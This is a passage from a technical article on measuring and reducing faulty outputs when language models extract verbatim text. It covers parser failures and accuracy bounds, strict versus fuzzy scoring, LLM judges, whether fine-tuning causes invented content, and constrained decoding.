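One-to-one matching prevents this. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) pairs extracted facts with reference facts, using each fact at most once and making the overall similarity within pairs as high as possible. A language model then checks whether the facts in each pair mean the same. In the Larkford answer, line A could pair with sentence 2 and line C with sentence 5. Line B might then be paired with sentence 7, the only one left, but the check should reject that pair.

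### What happens when the program drops an output

Suppose a test set has ten passages. A model's outputs for nine of them have an average F1 of 0.85, and the tenth is the Larkford answer, which the parser rejects because of the remark in line E. The model scores 0.85 if that answer is left out and 0.765 if it counts as zero. If a more lenient parser recovers the answer, the model scores 0.79 under the strictest rule in the table above and 0.845 under the most generous one.

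The same reasoning gives a bound for any test set. Let $k$ be the share of items that the scorer keeps, $s$ the accuracy on those items, and $a$ the unknown accuracy that the model would have on the rest if somebody could read its answers. The accuracy on all items is

$$A = ks + (1-k)a$$

Since $a$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$ks \;\le\; A \;\le\; ks + (1-k)$$

With $k = 0.9$ and $s = 0.85$, the accuracy on all items lies between 0.765 and 0.865. The reported 0.85 is close to the top of this range, and it would be right only if the model were as accurate on the discarded items as on the others. This is often doubtful, because long or confusing passages are harder to label and more likely to produce broken outputs. A project that retries each essay and drops it after five failed attempts may be removing its hardest essays.

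The bound can also show that a ranking is unreliable. A second model with an accuracy of 0.82 and no unreadable outputs scores below the first model's 0.85 but within its range, so the scores don't show which model labels better. For a user who needs an answer to every item, the second model is the better choice because it gives a correct, readable answer 82% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the first.

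The width of the range is $1-k$, so dropping a few outputs does little harm. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares models' judgements of blame and responsibility, excluded 1.51% of outputs, so the range over the whole collection is only 0.015 wide. It still reports the share of valid outputs for each model, because a good score means little if the model seldom gave a readable answer. Leaving failures out was also reasonable in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), because they stayed below 3% for every model and each kind of failure was about equally common in the conditions the study compared.

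Even when few responses are unreadable overall, the rate can be much higher for a particular model. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway yes-or-no judgements, the software could not read 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.09%). The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The study therefore filled in every missing answer twice, once to weaken its main result as much as possible and once to strengthen it as much as possible. The direction of the effect never changed, but its size remained uncertain.

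*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared three ways of handling unreadable ratings, which made up 23% of the output from the smallest of its seven models. Counting them all as positive, counting them all as negative or dropping them changed the error rate by at most 0.061 for any model. This is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the worst case, in which every unreadable rating is wrong. Counting them all as positive, for example, makes the ratings of truly positive items correct.

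Some models fail so completely that they can't be scored. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether biomedical claims were supported, contradicted or unaddressed, and to write out the evidence. On a test set of 1,752 claims, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B produced no label that a strict parser could read. They left it out of their performance comparisons but kept it in their records with the reason, which is much better than deleting it.

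The exclusion still affects how good fine-tuning looks. The average macro-F1 was 0.447 over 13 complete runs of fine-tuned models and 0.394 over 44 runs of models without fine-tuning or retrieved documents. Adding one fine-tuned run with a score of zero would lower the fine-tuned average to 0.415 and remove more than half of the difference.

Researchers also disagree about what a failure implies about the model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excluded unreadable answers from accuracy on the grounds that the models, not the parser, caused the failures, which seems a better reason to count them as wrong. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts completed but unreadable answers as wrong when it measures ordinary accuracy. In another test, where the models should decline to answer because every option is wrong, it excludes unreadable answers and tracks them separately. This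 makes sense because a broken output is neither a choice nor a refusal to choose.

### How Llama-3 lost five points

Elguendouze and colleagues provide the clearest example of a fine-tuned extractor whose score depends on how the scorer treats altered text. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce tagged copies of 402 persuasive essays from a website where people ask for feedback, transcripts of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016, and web comments on education. They trained for 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on a development set. For the essays, they repeated this procedure with five random seeds.

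The scoring software converts the tags in a copy into B, I and O labels and compares the copy with the reference position by position. Under the strict rule, it evaluates only tokens that are identical in both texts at the same position. A single inserted word shifts all later tokens out of position, which can exclude them from the evaluation.

Suppose a model copies the Larkford passage with tags but writes "Cars make the street far too dangerous". It tags sentences 2 and 5 correctly and misses sentence 7. The first 50 of the passage's 87 words are in the right position, but the other 37 are one place too late, so none of them matches the reference word in the same position.

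| Treatment of the 37 displaced words | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 50 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Counted as errors | 50 of 87 | 0.57 |
| Realigned with the source, then scored | 77 of 87 | 0.89 |

Excluding the displaced words gives a perfect score because the missed claim is among them. Counting them as errors records 37 errors for one extra word. Realigning them gives the most sensible result, with ten wrong labels for the ten words of sentence 7.

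Elguendouze and colleagues added two such rules. Sequence alignment recovers the matching text on either side of an alteration, and a fidelity-aware version also accepts harmless changes such as a different spelling. The essay results are averages over the five seeds.

| Model | Text preserved exactly | Strict macro-F1 | Sequence alignment | Fidelity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.11% | 0.8233 | 0.8233 | 0.8228 |
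| GPT-2-XL | 99.77% | 0.8419 | 0.8406 | 0.8409 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.10% | 0.8931 | 0.8451 | 0.8471 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for OPT and GPT-2, which altered less than 1% of the text. Llama-3 altered 7.9% according to the detailed figures, although the paper's text gives 7.2%. Synonyms and spelling changes account for 0.4 percentage points of the 7.9%, and insertions and deletions for another 1.4. Most of the rest, 5.6 points, belongs to a category that includes loops and unrelated substitutions.

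The researchers attribute Llama-3's lower score to formatting and generation failures rather than failures to recognise arguments. They found three faults in the decoding settings. The output limit was sometimes too low, which cut copies short. A ban on repeated n-grams sometimes triggered loops, although such bans are meant to prevent them. They had also switched off top-k, which restricts the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens. They think this made word substitutions more likely, but that seems doubtful because decoding was already almost greedy at a temperature of 0.01 and a top-p of 0.1.

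The paper describes its strict rule in two ways. According to the method section, the software excludes misaligned tokens and the tokens after them, but according to an appendix, altered text counts as an error. Llama-3's score fell when tokens were recovered, which fits the method section's description, because the score should have risen if those tokens had previously counted as errors.

On that reading, the strict score of 0.8931 describes only the parts of the essays where Llama-3's copy stayed aligned with the original, and including the other parts lowers the score. If macro-F1 behaved like accuracy and the scorer had excluded exactly 7.9% of the text, the selection bound would be 0.82 to 0.90. Macro-F1 is not an average over tokens, so this range is only a rough guide, but 0.8451 falls inside it.

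Missing text, broken tags and wrong labels all lower the aligned score, and the published results don't separate them, so the drop doesn't show that Llama-3 is bad at recognising claims. Some of the loss might disappear with a higher output limit and no n-gram ban.

It does weaken two comparisons. Llama-3's lead over GPT-2, which has about a fifth as many parameters, shrinks from 5.1 points to 0.5, which is less than the variation between seeds. The paper also says that Llama-3 beats the strongest earlier system, a 2017 classifier with hand-designed features and a macro-F1 of 0.8670. This is true only under the strict rule, not the other two. The older system labels the source's own tokens, so its labels can't become misaligned with the text, but its score may come from a different training/test split of the essays.

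For the debates and web comments, Elguendouze and colleagues report only strict scores for the fine-tuned models. Among these models, Llama-3 scored highest on the web comments (0.5615) and lowest on the debates (0.7091). These figures don't show how much text the strict rule left out. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, gave only strict scores for the essays too. Llama-3 led on the essays with 0.8778, but readers could not see that its lead might depend on the scoring rule.

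### Different claims with nearly the same score

Clearly different outputs can also receive similar scores. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* describes a team's attempts to extract the main claim from social media posts. The reference claims are short rewrites, so exact matching would be useless. The organisers used METEOR, which measures word overlap with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives credit for related word forms and synonyms.

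Most of the team's methods scored about 0.27 on 1,170 validation posts, and the team could see how they differed only by reading the outputs. One post gave a US senator's salary as $174,000, described a picture as Joe Biden's house and added "seems legit". Some methods extracted only the salary, while others included the suggestion that the house was too expensive for that salary. The reference claim mentioned a large estate bought on a senator's salary but left out both the amount and the suspicion.

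Scores at this level mean little, because a trivial baseline does almost as well. Copying the first 100 characters of each post scored 0.24 on the validation set and 0.23 on the test set, where it beat two teams. A fine-tuned DeepSeek model scored 0.25 and often began its answers with "the essential primary claim is".

FLAN-T5-Large, a fine-tuned model with 783 million parameters, had the best score, reaching 0.557 on the validation set but only 0.37 on the test set. The team observed that it imitated the style of the reference claims and often produced text that was not a proper claim, such as "A Holocaust story told in the New York Times". With another method, a second pass of revision lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.24, but the team often found the resulting claims more concise. The team's preferences are weak evidence because it read only the first few validation examples and knew which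 method had produced each claim.

### Looser matching

A looser rule is the obvious fix for an overly strict one. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) used four prompts to ask two models for the brand, colour, size and material of 200 products. They scored the 6,400 answers twice, once with a fuzzy match that counted an answer as correct if the shorter text was at least 80% similar to some stretch of the longer one.

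| Model | Exact match | Fuzzy match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.622 |

Changing the matching rule raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.12, while the two models differed by only 0.005 under fuzzy matching. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the evaluation method matters far more than the choice of model. This is a good reason not to compare scores from papers that use different rules. But the new rule raised both models' scores by similar amounts and did not change their ranking, and less similar models would have differed by more.

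Of the 3,172 answers that failed the exact match, 737 passed the fuzzy one. The researchers inspected 50 of these and judged all 50 correct. *Problem Solved?* (2025), which extracts fields from business documents, made a similar check of 91 answers that only fuzzy matching had accepted and found that about 98% were correct.

The method can still accept wrong values in short fields. If the reference is "65 inches" and the model returns "55 inches", only one of the nine characters differs, so the similarity is 89% and the wrong size passes. Dwivedi and Soni's formula also gives 100% whenever one text contains the other, and they count "Purple and silver" as correct when the reference is "Purple". They acknowledge that fuzzy matching can accept wrong partial matches.

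### Judges and human readers

A language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which character counts can't do. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of marking answers from 36 open models on 15 tasks, four of which required an answer from a supplied passage. One method used a regex, a fixed search pattern, to find the words "Final answer" and then calculated a word-overlap score. Another used a small encoder, also called BERT-as-a-Judge, trained for the purpose. The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels that the paper treated as correct.

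| Method | HotpotQA | SQuAD-v2 | CoQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex and word overlap | 75.6% | 72.3% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| JudgeLM 33B, a model trained to judge | 42.2% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B, a general model | 89.6% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 90.8% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The better judges were clearly more accurate than the regex, but they still misjudged about one answer in ten. JudgeLM was far less accurate than the regex. The correct labels came from another language model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212.

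The study also separates parsing failures from matching failures. On the passage tasks, the regex method underestimated the accuracy of the smallest Llama-3 model by 24 percentage points, 18 of which came from answers it couldn't parse. It underestimated Gemma-3 4B by 31 points, even though that model almost always followed the format. A better parser would not have helped, because Gemma's answers failed to match the reference answers only because they were longer.

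These labels concern meaning, so a good judge should accept "risky" for "dangerous". That is correct in question answering, but in a quotation the substitution is an error, and the judge would miss it. A plain text search finds such errors more reliably and with less compute.

Judges are also lenient, and using several of them doesn't necessarily help. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), fourteen language models checked other models' outputs, and all fourteen missed the same 26% of the invalid ones, so no vote among them could have caught those. The judges' own answers were unusable for 9.7% of the outputs, which therefore received no label. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges produced malformed JSON, endless repetition and refusals, so a judge can add to the failures it is supposed to measure.

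Small alterations are particularly hard for judges to notice. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual texts and asked fourteen models whether each text contained one. Most scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would score 50%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached about 85% but was less successful at locating the error. The models had to rely on their own knowledge, so these figures probably understate how well a judge would do if it could compare an extraction with its source.

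Human readers can catch what both software and judges miss, but they also disagree. Deka and Singh had two biotechnology students and two language models rate 100 outputs. At least three of the four agreed on how well the evidence supported the claim for only 45 outputs. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary outputs should be higher.

The reference labels are human judgements too. On the essays that Elguendouze and colleagues used, agreement between human annotators corresponds to a macro-F1 of 0.886. The researchers also found cases where a model tagged a plausible claim that the annotators had left unmarked. When models score near that level, a difference of a point or two may reflect the annotators' choices more than the models' ability.

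It therefore makes sense to use software to count duplicates and check exact wording, a judge to compare the meaning of altered lines, and people to read a random sample and estimate how often the judge is wrong. The readers should not know which model wrote each output, and their sample should include both lines the judge accepted and lines it rejected.

### What a study should report

Most of what a reader needs is a handful of counts. The Larkford answer would produce these:

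| What to report | Larkford answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the parser could not read | 0 or 1 of 1, depending on the parser | Gives $k$, and with it the range for the true accuracy |
| Outputs discarded, and after how many attempts | 0 of 1 | Separates a model that works from one that works on easy passages |
| Lines of unrequested text | 1 of 5 | Lowers precision if the parser keeps them |
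| Surplus copies | 1 of 5 | Disappears from the score after deduplication |
| Extracted lines that are not verbatim | 2 of 4, one altered and one invented | Shows whether anybody can quote the output |
| F1 under each rule | 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80 | Shows how much the result depends on the scorer |

Parser failures need a separate rate for each model and condition, since the worst model's rate in *AMEL* was four times the overall rate. Extra copies need their own count because they can distort other rates. If the model had repeated line A a hundred times, the share of its output that was invented would have fallen to about 1% without the model becoming more accurate.

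A study should also identify the exact version of the reference data. Peng and colleagues found that the number of event mentions in one dataset ranged from 5,055 to 5,349 across common preparation methods. Of the 116 papers they surveyed, 61% neither named the preparation method nor released code. If researchers publish the raw outputs and the scoring program, anyone who prefers a different scoring rule can apply it without running the models again.

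## Whether fine-tuning reduces or causes the failures

Llama-3 altered almost 8% of the essay text that Elguendouze and colleagues had fine-tuned it to copy, but that figure alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning made its copying better or worse. Researchers who compared models before and after fine-tuning have reached opposite conclusions. Some found that it removed most of what they called hallucinations, while others found that it made them far more common, even in a model that had almost never invented anything.

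### Two claims about the same training

One claim is that fine-tuning reduces these failures by teaching a model to follow the output format and copy from the input. If every training answer consists of exact extracts, the model should add, alter and invent less text than it did with a prompt alone. The opposing claim is that fine-tuning causes failures because the model learns what answers usually contain and writes this even when the passage doesn't support it.

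Both can be true, because the training loss rewards anything that makes the correct answer more probable. Let $X$ be the passage and $Y$ the training answer. A model that ignores the passage and learns only how common each answer is can reduce its average loss per answer to the entropy $H(Y)$, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. A model that also uses the passage can reduce it to $H(Y \mid X)$. The most that training can gain from making the model use the passage is therefore

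$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose a training set has 1,000 answers, each a different sentence copied from its passage. A model that ignores the passages has an average loss of at least log 1,000, or about 6.9, while a model that copies the right sentence can bring the loss close to zero. If the answers instead consist of four stock sentences in equal numbers, a model that ignores the passages can reach a loss of log 4, or about 1.4, so learning to use the passages can lower the loss by only another 1.4 or so.

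### Court rulings and clinical notes

In argument extraction, models preserved roughly 3% to 60% of the text when prompted and 92% to 99.8% after fine-tuning. *Who Argues What?* (La Cava, Monea and Greco, 2026) reports a similar gap in US election debates, where the fine-tuned models preserved at least 94.6% of the text and the best alternative preserved 83.4%. Their training answers contain the speaker's full words plus tags, so any change of wording raises the loss. Elguendouze and colleagues' fine-tuned models still altered some text, even after the researchers stressed verbatim copying in the instructions.

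*The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction* (Vargas, González Coene and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models invent an answer when the text doesn't contain one. The models had to extract the percentages of physical and psychological disability and the sums awarded from Spanish-language court rulings on traffic accidents in Argentina. Other software first selected the most relevant segments of each ruling. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA models with a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation, using training answers that GPT-4 Turbo drafted and people corrected.

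The test for invented figures used segments that did not contain the requested figure. LLaMA-2 7B did very badly on these before fine-tuning, which improved its result by 47.8 percentage points. LLaMA-2 70B seldom invented figures even before fine-tuning, and improved by 7.8 points. Both improvements would fit a test of 90 segments, where they would be differences of 43 and 7 segments.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the whole task, including the selection of segments, from 61.7% to 79.4% for LLaMA-2 70B, but only from 76.6% to 77.2% for the newer LLaMA-3 8B. GPT-4 Turbo reached 86.1% with a prompt alone.

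*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method reduced hallucinations by 89.9%. The model, Mistral Nemo, read notes that medical students had written for a US licensing exam. For each clinical case, it received a list of features, such as particular symptoms, and had to extract the words in the note that expressed each one. The errors counted here are from the larger of two test sets, which had 20,360 annotated features.

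| Model | Hallucinated features | Missed features |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo with worked examples in the prompt | 3,081 | 6,376 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes | 465 | 957 |
| After two-stage fine-tuning on 700 notes | 311 | 708 |

The 89.9% is the drop from 3,081 to 311, so the baseline is the same model without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes had already reduced the count by 84.9%. The last row adds seven times as many notes and a second training stage, which penalises the model for confident wrong answers, so the counts don't separate the two effects. The second stage seems to help by itself, since it raised F1 from 0.952 to 0.973 with 100 notes.

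This study counted an extracted feature as a hallucination if it didn't match what the experts had annotated. One model output, "Denies dyspnea", was in the note but counted as an error because the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same. Before errors were counted, software checked every model's output against the note and removed text that it couldn't find there, allowing for misspellings and rewording. The 89.9% therefore mostly reflects better choices of what to extract, and gives little information about how often the models invented text.

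### Student essays

Higher scores can come with more failed runs. In *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 3,353 essays by US school students. The models had to divide each essay into arguments, label each argument's type and rate its quality.

Fine-tuning helped a great deal with the first two tasks. When the essays were already divided into arguments, the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B reached a macro-F1 of 79.7 for argument type, compared with 47.6 when it was given three examples in the prompt instead. Fine-tuning tended to worsen the scores for quality.

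Favero and colleagues repeated a run up to five times if the output had the wrong format, and discarded the argument or essay if the retries also failed. They report that fine-tuned models needed more retries and failed more often than prompted ones, but they give no rates. The exception was prompted Qwen 2.5 7B, which had the highest failure rate of all.

This is weak evidence against fine-tuning because the two groups of models were given different tasks. For argument type and quality, a prompted model labelled one argument at a time and returned a short piece of JSON, while a fine-tuned model had to reproduce the whole essay with the labels inserted. Favero and colleagues had tried prompting small models to reproduce the essay too, but the models added words, left out passages and inserted extra separators. The fine-tuned models' extra failures may therefore come from the longer output.

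Output length can't explain all of the failures. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini failed so often when they had to give only the type or only the quality that the paper has no scores for them on those tasks. The same models worked when they had to give both labels, even though they also had to copy the whole essay. Favero and colleagues suspect that the training settings were unsuitable or the models were unstable.

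The high scores are also weak evidence that the models copied faithfully. Small models often corrected the students' spelling, so the researchers ran a spelling checker on the essays first. The table of correct and incorrect types for the fine-tuned Llama model adds up to about 386 arguments, while the test set has 3,711. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the scores may describe only a small part of the test set.

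### Invented figures in financial summaries

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can cause a model to invent content. Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on synthetic examples of financial writing and asked it to summarise 240 texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, such as sums of money. The table shows how often software flagged an invented amount of money in the summary.

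| Training data | Examples | All texts | Texts without absolute amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| More financial writing | 3,500 | 64.6% | not reported |
| Financial writing, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last model, but its detailed results support 90.8%. The 5.4% for the original model is probably also too high. Li and Liu inspected that model's flagged summaries of annual reports and found that it had copied real amounts, which the software wrongly flagged as invented. The last column is more reliable, because any amount of money in a summary of those texts must be invented.

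The fine-tuned models kept inserting the same values into summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries from the model trained on 1,000 examples, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those from the model that also learned calculations. One source text reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no sums of money. The original model repeated the 142%, but the model trained on 1,000 examples replaced it with 13% and added revenue of USD 1.3 billion.

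Stock phrases in the training answers could produce this behaviour. If most training summaries mention operating cash flow, whatever the input says, a model trained on them can end up mentioning it every time under greedy decoding. Li and Liu used greedy decoding, and "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from their model trained on 1,000 examples.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the invented figures. A version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model did so on none. But the version trained on both calculations and financial writing invented more amounts than the one trained on financial writing alone.

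Training on more data of a single type led to a different failure, repetition. The model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing looped on all 27 synthetic inputs that Li and Liu counted, mostly repeating true statements until it reached the length limit. This left little room for invented amounts, so their measured rate fell to 64.6%.

The loops also weaken Li and Liu's evidence about calculations. They compare the 64.6% with the 90.8% for the mixed training set of the same size to show that the type of data matters more than its volume. The loops lowered one of these figures, although Li and Liu describe the 26.2-point gap as unaffected by them. The harm from the financial writing is much clearer than any additional harm from the questions and calculations.

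These results show that one pass through 1,000 examples can be enough to make a model that rarely invented text do so more often. They concern summarisation, where the model is supposed to write new sentences, and the training data were synthetic, so they don't show how often a model trained on exact extracts would invent text.

### Explanations with some experimental support

Models may learn to invent content when their training answers contain information missing from the input. Vargas and colleagues came close to a controlled test. Their first training set had 1,120 examples, some of which asked for a figure that was not in the segment the model saw. To reduce the loss on such an example, a model has to produce a figure it can't read. Removing these examples left 861, and training on the smaller set raised accuracy by 9.4 points. The gain is about 11 of the 120 test answers, and the comparison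 didn't measure how often the models invented content.

A similar mismatch may explain a result from medicine. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to turn summaries of hospital stays into instructions for patients going home. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations with prompting alone and 57 after fine-tuning on instructions written by clinicians. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8, while statements that contradicted the source fell from 8 to 7.

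The fine-tuned model had mainly learned to add content that wasn't in its input. Clinicians who write such instructions often know more about the patient than the summary contains, so their text probably includes details missing from it. The study didn't test this explanation.

The same team also tried preference training, which other researchers have used against loops. A detector flagged unsupported statements in the model's own summaries, the model revised them, and the revised version became the preferred answer. This reduced the count to 15. Both the training method and the answers changed, so the result doesn't prove that cleaner answers caused the reduction.

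Extraction datasets can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an annotator types "risky" where the Larkford passage has "dangerous", training on that example rewards the model for changing the word. La Cava and colleagues found altered or missing words and punctuation in the existing annotations of their debates. They restored the original text before training but didn't measure how much this helped.

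The task also seems to matter. On three tasks, Li and Liu gave scores from 1 to 5 to the original model and the one trained on 1,000 examples.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Extraction of key points | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Extraction of risk factors | 3.6 | 4.4 |

One round of training made a model better at extraction and much worse at summarisation. Each task had only ten test texts, and the automatic scores also rewarded good structure. The training set included examples of all three tasks, so the difference could come from the training answers for each task rather than from the tasks themselves.

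Other work on financial text also suggests that the subject matter isn't the cause of the failures. The review *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* describes research on FinCausal, a dataset for extracting causes and effects from financial documents. In that research, better prompts and worked examples helped somewhat, but fine-tuning was essential for minimising hallucinations.

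The findings disagree partly because the models performed differently before fine-tuning. LLaMA-2 7B often invented figures, so it had a lot of room to improve, while Li and Liu's original model almost never did. Vargas and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped better models less, adding 17.7 points of accuracy to LLaMA-2 70B but less than one to LLaMA-3 8B. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a developer who starts with a current model should expect a smaller gain. But a strong baseline doesn't explain why Li and Liu's model became so much worse.

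Evidence from a labelling task supports using varied training data. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports how often models assigned exactly the right diagnostic codes. After a first round of fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B did so for 93.8% of texts with medical abbreviations but only 3.85% of texts with several conditions at once. A model eight times as large reached only 5.24% on texts with several conditions. A second round of fine-tuning raised the small model's score on these texts to 98.04%, so its low score had been due to the first round's training rather than the model's size.

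It is less certain that varied training data prevents invented content or loops. Li and Liu attribute the loops they observed to thousands of training examples with very similar sentences. Consistent with this, the loops appeared on synthetic inputs, which resembled the training data, but rarely on real reports. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) warns against relying on a single dataset and recommends training on several related tasks, but it bases this advice on a review of earlier work.

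Training only on correct answers may leave plausible errors almost as likely as before. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, using multiple-choice questions and controlling how many wrong answers the training included. Correct examples alone did not significantly lower the likelihood of plausible wrong answers. Models also trained on wrong answers identified them more accurately, and near misses had the greatest influence. In extraction, a near miss would be a sentence copied with "risky" where the input has "dangerous". The result suggests that training on such examples could help, but multiple-choice questions don't require a model to copy anything.

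### Empty answers and training length

Some passages contain no claims, so the correct extraction is empty. If every training answer contains at least one sentence, the model learns never to give an empty answer, so it will probably write something for these passages too. Adding passages with empty answers to the training data would give it examples of writing nothing.

None of these studies measured how much it would help to train on examples where the model should leave out an answer. Vargas and colleagues discarded segments that lacked the requested figure, though they considered keeping them and labelling them as empty. Li and Liu suggest training on examples where the model should leave figures out, but didn't test this. Abumelha and colleagues' training data probably contained many empty answers, because their task allows one when a note doesn't mention a feature, but they didn't compare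 results with and without them.

In the court rulings, Vargas and colleagues' fine-tuned models became better at handling segments without the requested figure, although the researchers had chosen not to add empty answers to the cleaned training set. The models may have learned more precisely what kind of figure to extract, which would also help them detect when it was missing. Adding empty answers might improve this further, but it doesn't seem to be the only way to train models not to supply a wrong figure.

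Comparing the studies gives little support to the idea that longer training causes these failures. Li and Liu's models made a single pass through their data, which is only about 63 updates with 1,000 examples in batches of 16. Vargas and colleagues trained for three passes and saw fewer inventions. Elguendouze and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes, and their models still copied most of the text exactly. The studies differ in almost every other respect, so the comparison can't show that long training is safe.

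Favero and colleagues' models also failed after short training. Their training lasted 100 to 400 updates of eight essays each, less than one pass through the 3,353 essays. Too little training could explain some of their failures as easily as too much. To find out which, researchers would need to save one model at several points during training and count each kind of failure at every point.

The training objective can also cause repetition early in training. In Abumelha and colleagues' second training stage, the penalty for confident errors made the model collapse into redundant text about halfway through the first pass. They prevented this by smoothing the model's confidence estimates and gradually raising the threshold for the penalty.

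## Ways to keep the output tied to the source

Fine-tuning can make a wrong word unlikely, but only software around the model can rule it out. That software can block wrong words as the model writes, fetch sentences the model identifies by number, or compare the finished output with the source. Any of these methods can ensure exact wording, but they don't ensure that the model chooses the right sentences, and some make a wrong choice harder to notice.

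### Copying with every other word blocked

After the model calculates probabilities for the next token, constrained decoding limits which tokens can be chosen. When the output is a tagged copy of the source, the software tracks how much of the source the model has copied and whether a claim tag is open, and uses both to determine the set $A_t$ of permitted tokens.

| State of the copy | Permitted next tokens |
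|---|---|
| Source text remains, no tag open | The next source token or `<claim>` |
| Source text remains, tag open | The next source token or `</claim>` |
| Source text finished, tag open | `</claim>` |
| Source text finished, no tag open | The end-of-sequence token |

Every other token gets a probability of zero. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

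$$P_C(w \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{P(w \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\sum_{v \in A_t} P(v \mid y_{<t}, x)} \quad \text{if } w \in A_t$$

Here are three moments in a copy of the Larkford passage, with invented probabilities.

| Point in the copy | Before blocking | After blocking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| After "Cars make the street too", tag open | "risky" 0.50, "dangerous" 0.40, `</claim>` 0.02, others 0.08 | "dangerous" 0.95, `</claim>` 0.05 |
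| Before sentence 7, no tag open | "The" 0.60, `<claim>` 0.25, others 0.15 | "The" 0.71, `<claim>` 0.29 |
| After the last word, no tag open | "I" 0.50, end-of-sequence 0.30, others 0.20 | end-of-sequence 1.00 |

Greedy decoding now writes "dangerous" in the first row, although "risky" had the higher probability. In the last row it ends the output instead of starting a justification. In the middle row it writes "The" and copies sentence 7 without a tag, as it would without the constraint, so the answer still misses that claim.

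Deleting the tags always gives back the original passage, because every output token must be either a tag or the next token of the source, and the model can't stop before the source is finished. But these rules don't constrain which sentences the model tags as claims, so a copy that tagged only sentence 8, which gives the time of the meeting, would satisfy them.

The software also has to block `</claim>` directly after `<claim>`. Otherwise the model could open and close empty tags until it reached the output limit. With this rule, the model can add at most two tags per source token, so a passage of 87 tokens produces at most 262, counting each tag as one token. A developer who sets the output limit that high also avoids cutting the copy short, which was one of the faults in Llama-3's tagged essays. Elguendouze and colleagues suggest this kind of constraint for future work but did not test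 it.

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023) constrained models' output with a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. The grammar changed with each input because it contained the input's own words. In one task, a model had to copy a sentence and add labelled brackets around its grammatical parts. An output was valid if every word was present and every bracket closed. Without the grammar, 64.2% of the outputs from LLaMA-33B, an early open model, were valid. With it, all of them were. Many labels were still wrong, however. F1 for the brackets rose only from 42.9 to 54.6, while the best specialised parsers scored above 95.

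Tokenization causes a practical difficulty because the same string can often be split into tokens in several ways, and a tag placed next to a word can change the split. Geng and colleagues worked around this by adding spaces to force one split, which they admit is not a principled solution.

### When valid output is still wrong

A constraint guarantees only what its rules cover. If they cover JSON syntax and the permitted labels, the invented line D of the faulty answer passes:

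`{"text": "Residents of nearby streets would face heavier traffic.", "label": "claim"}`

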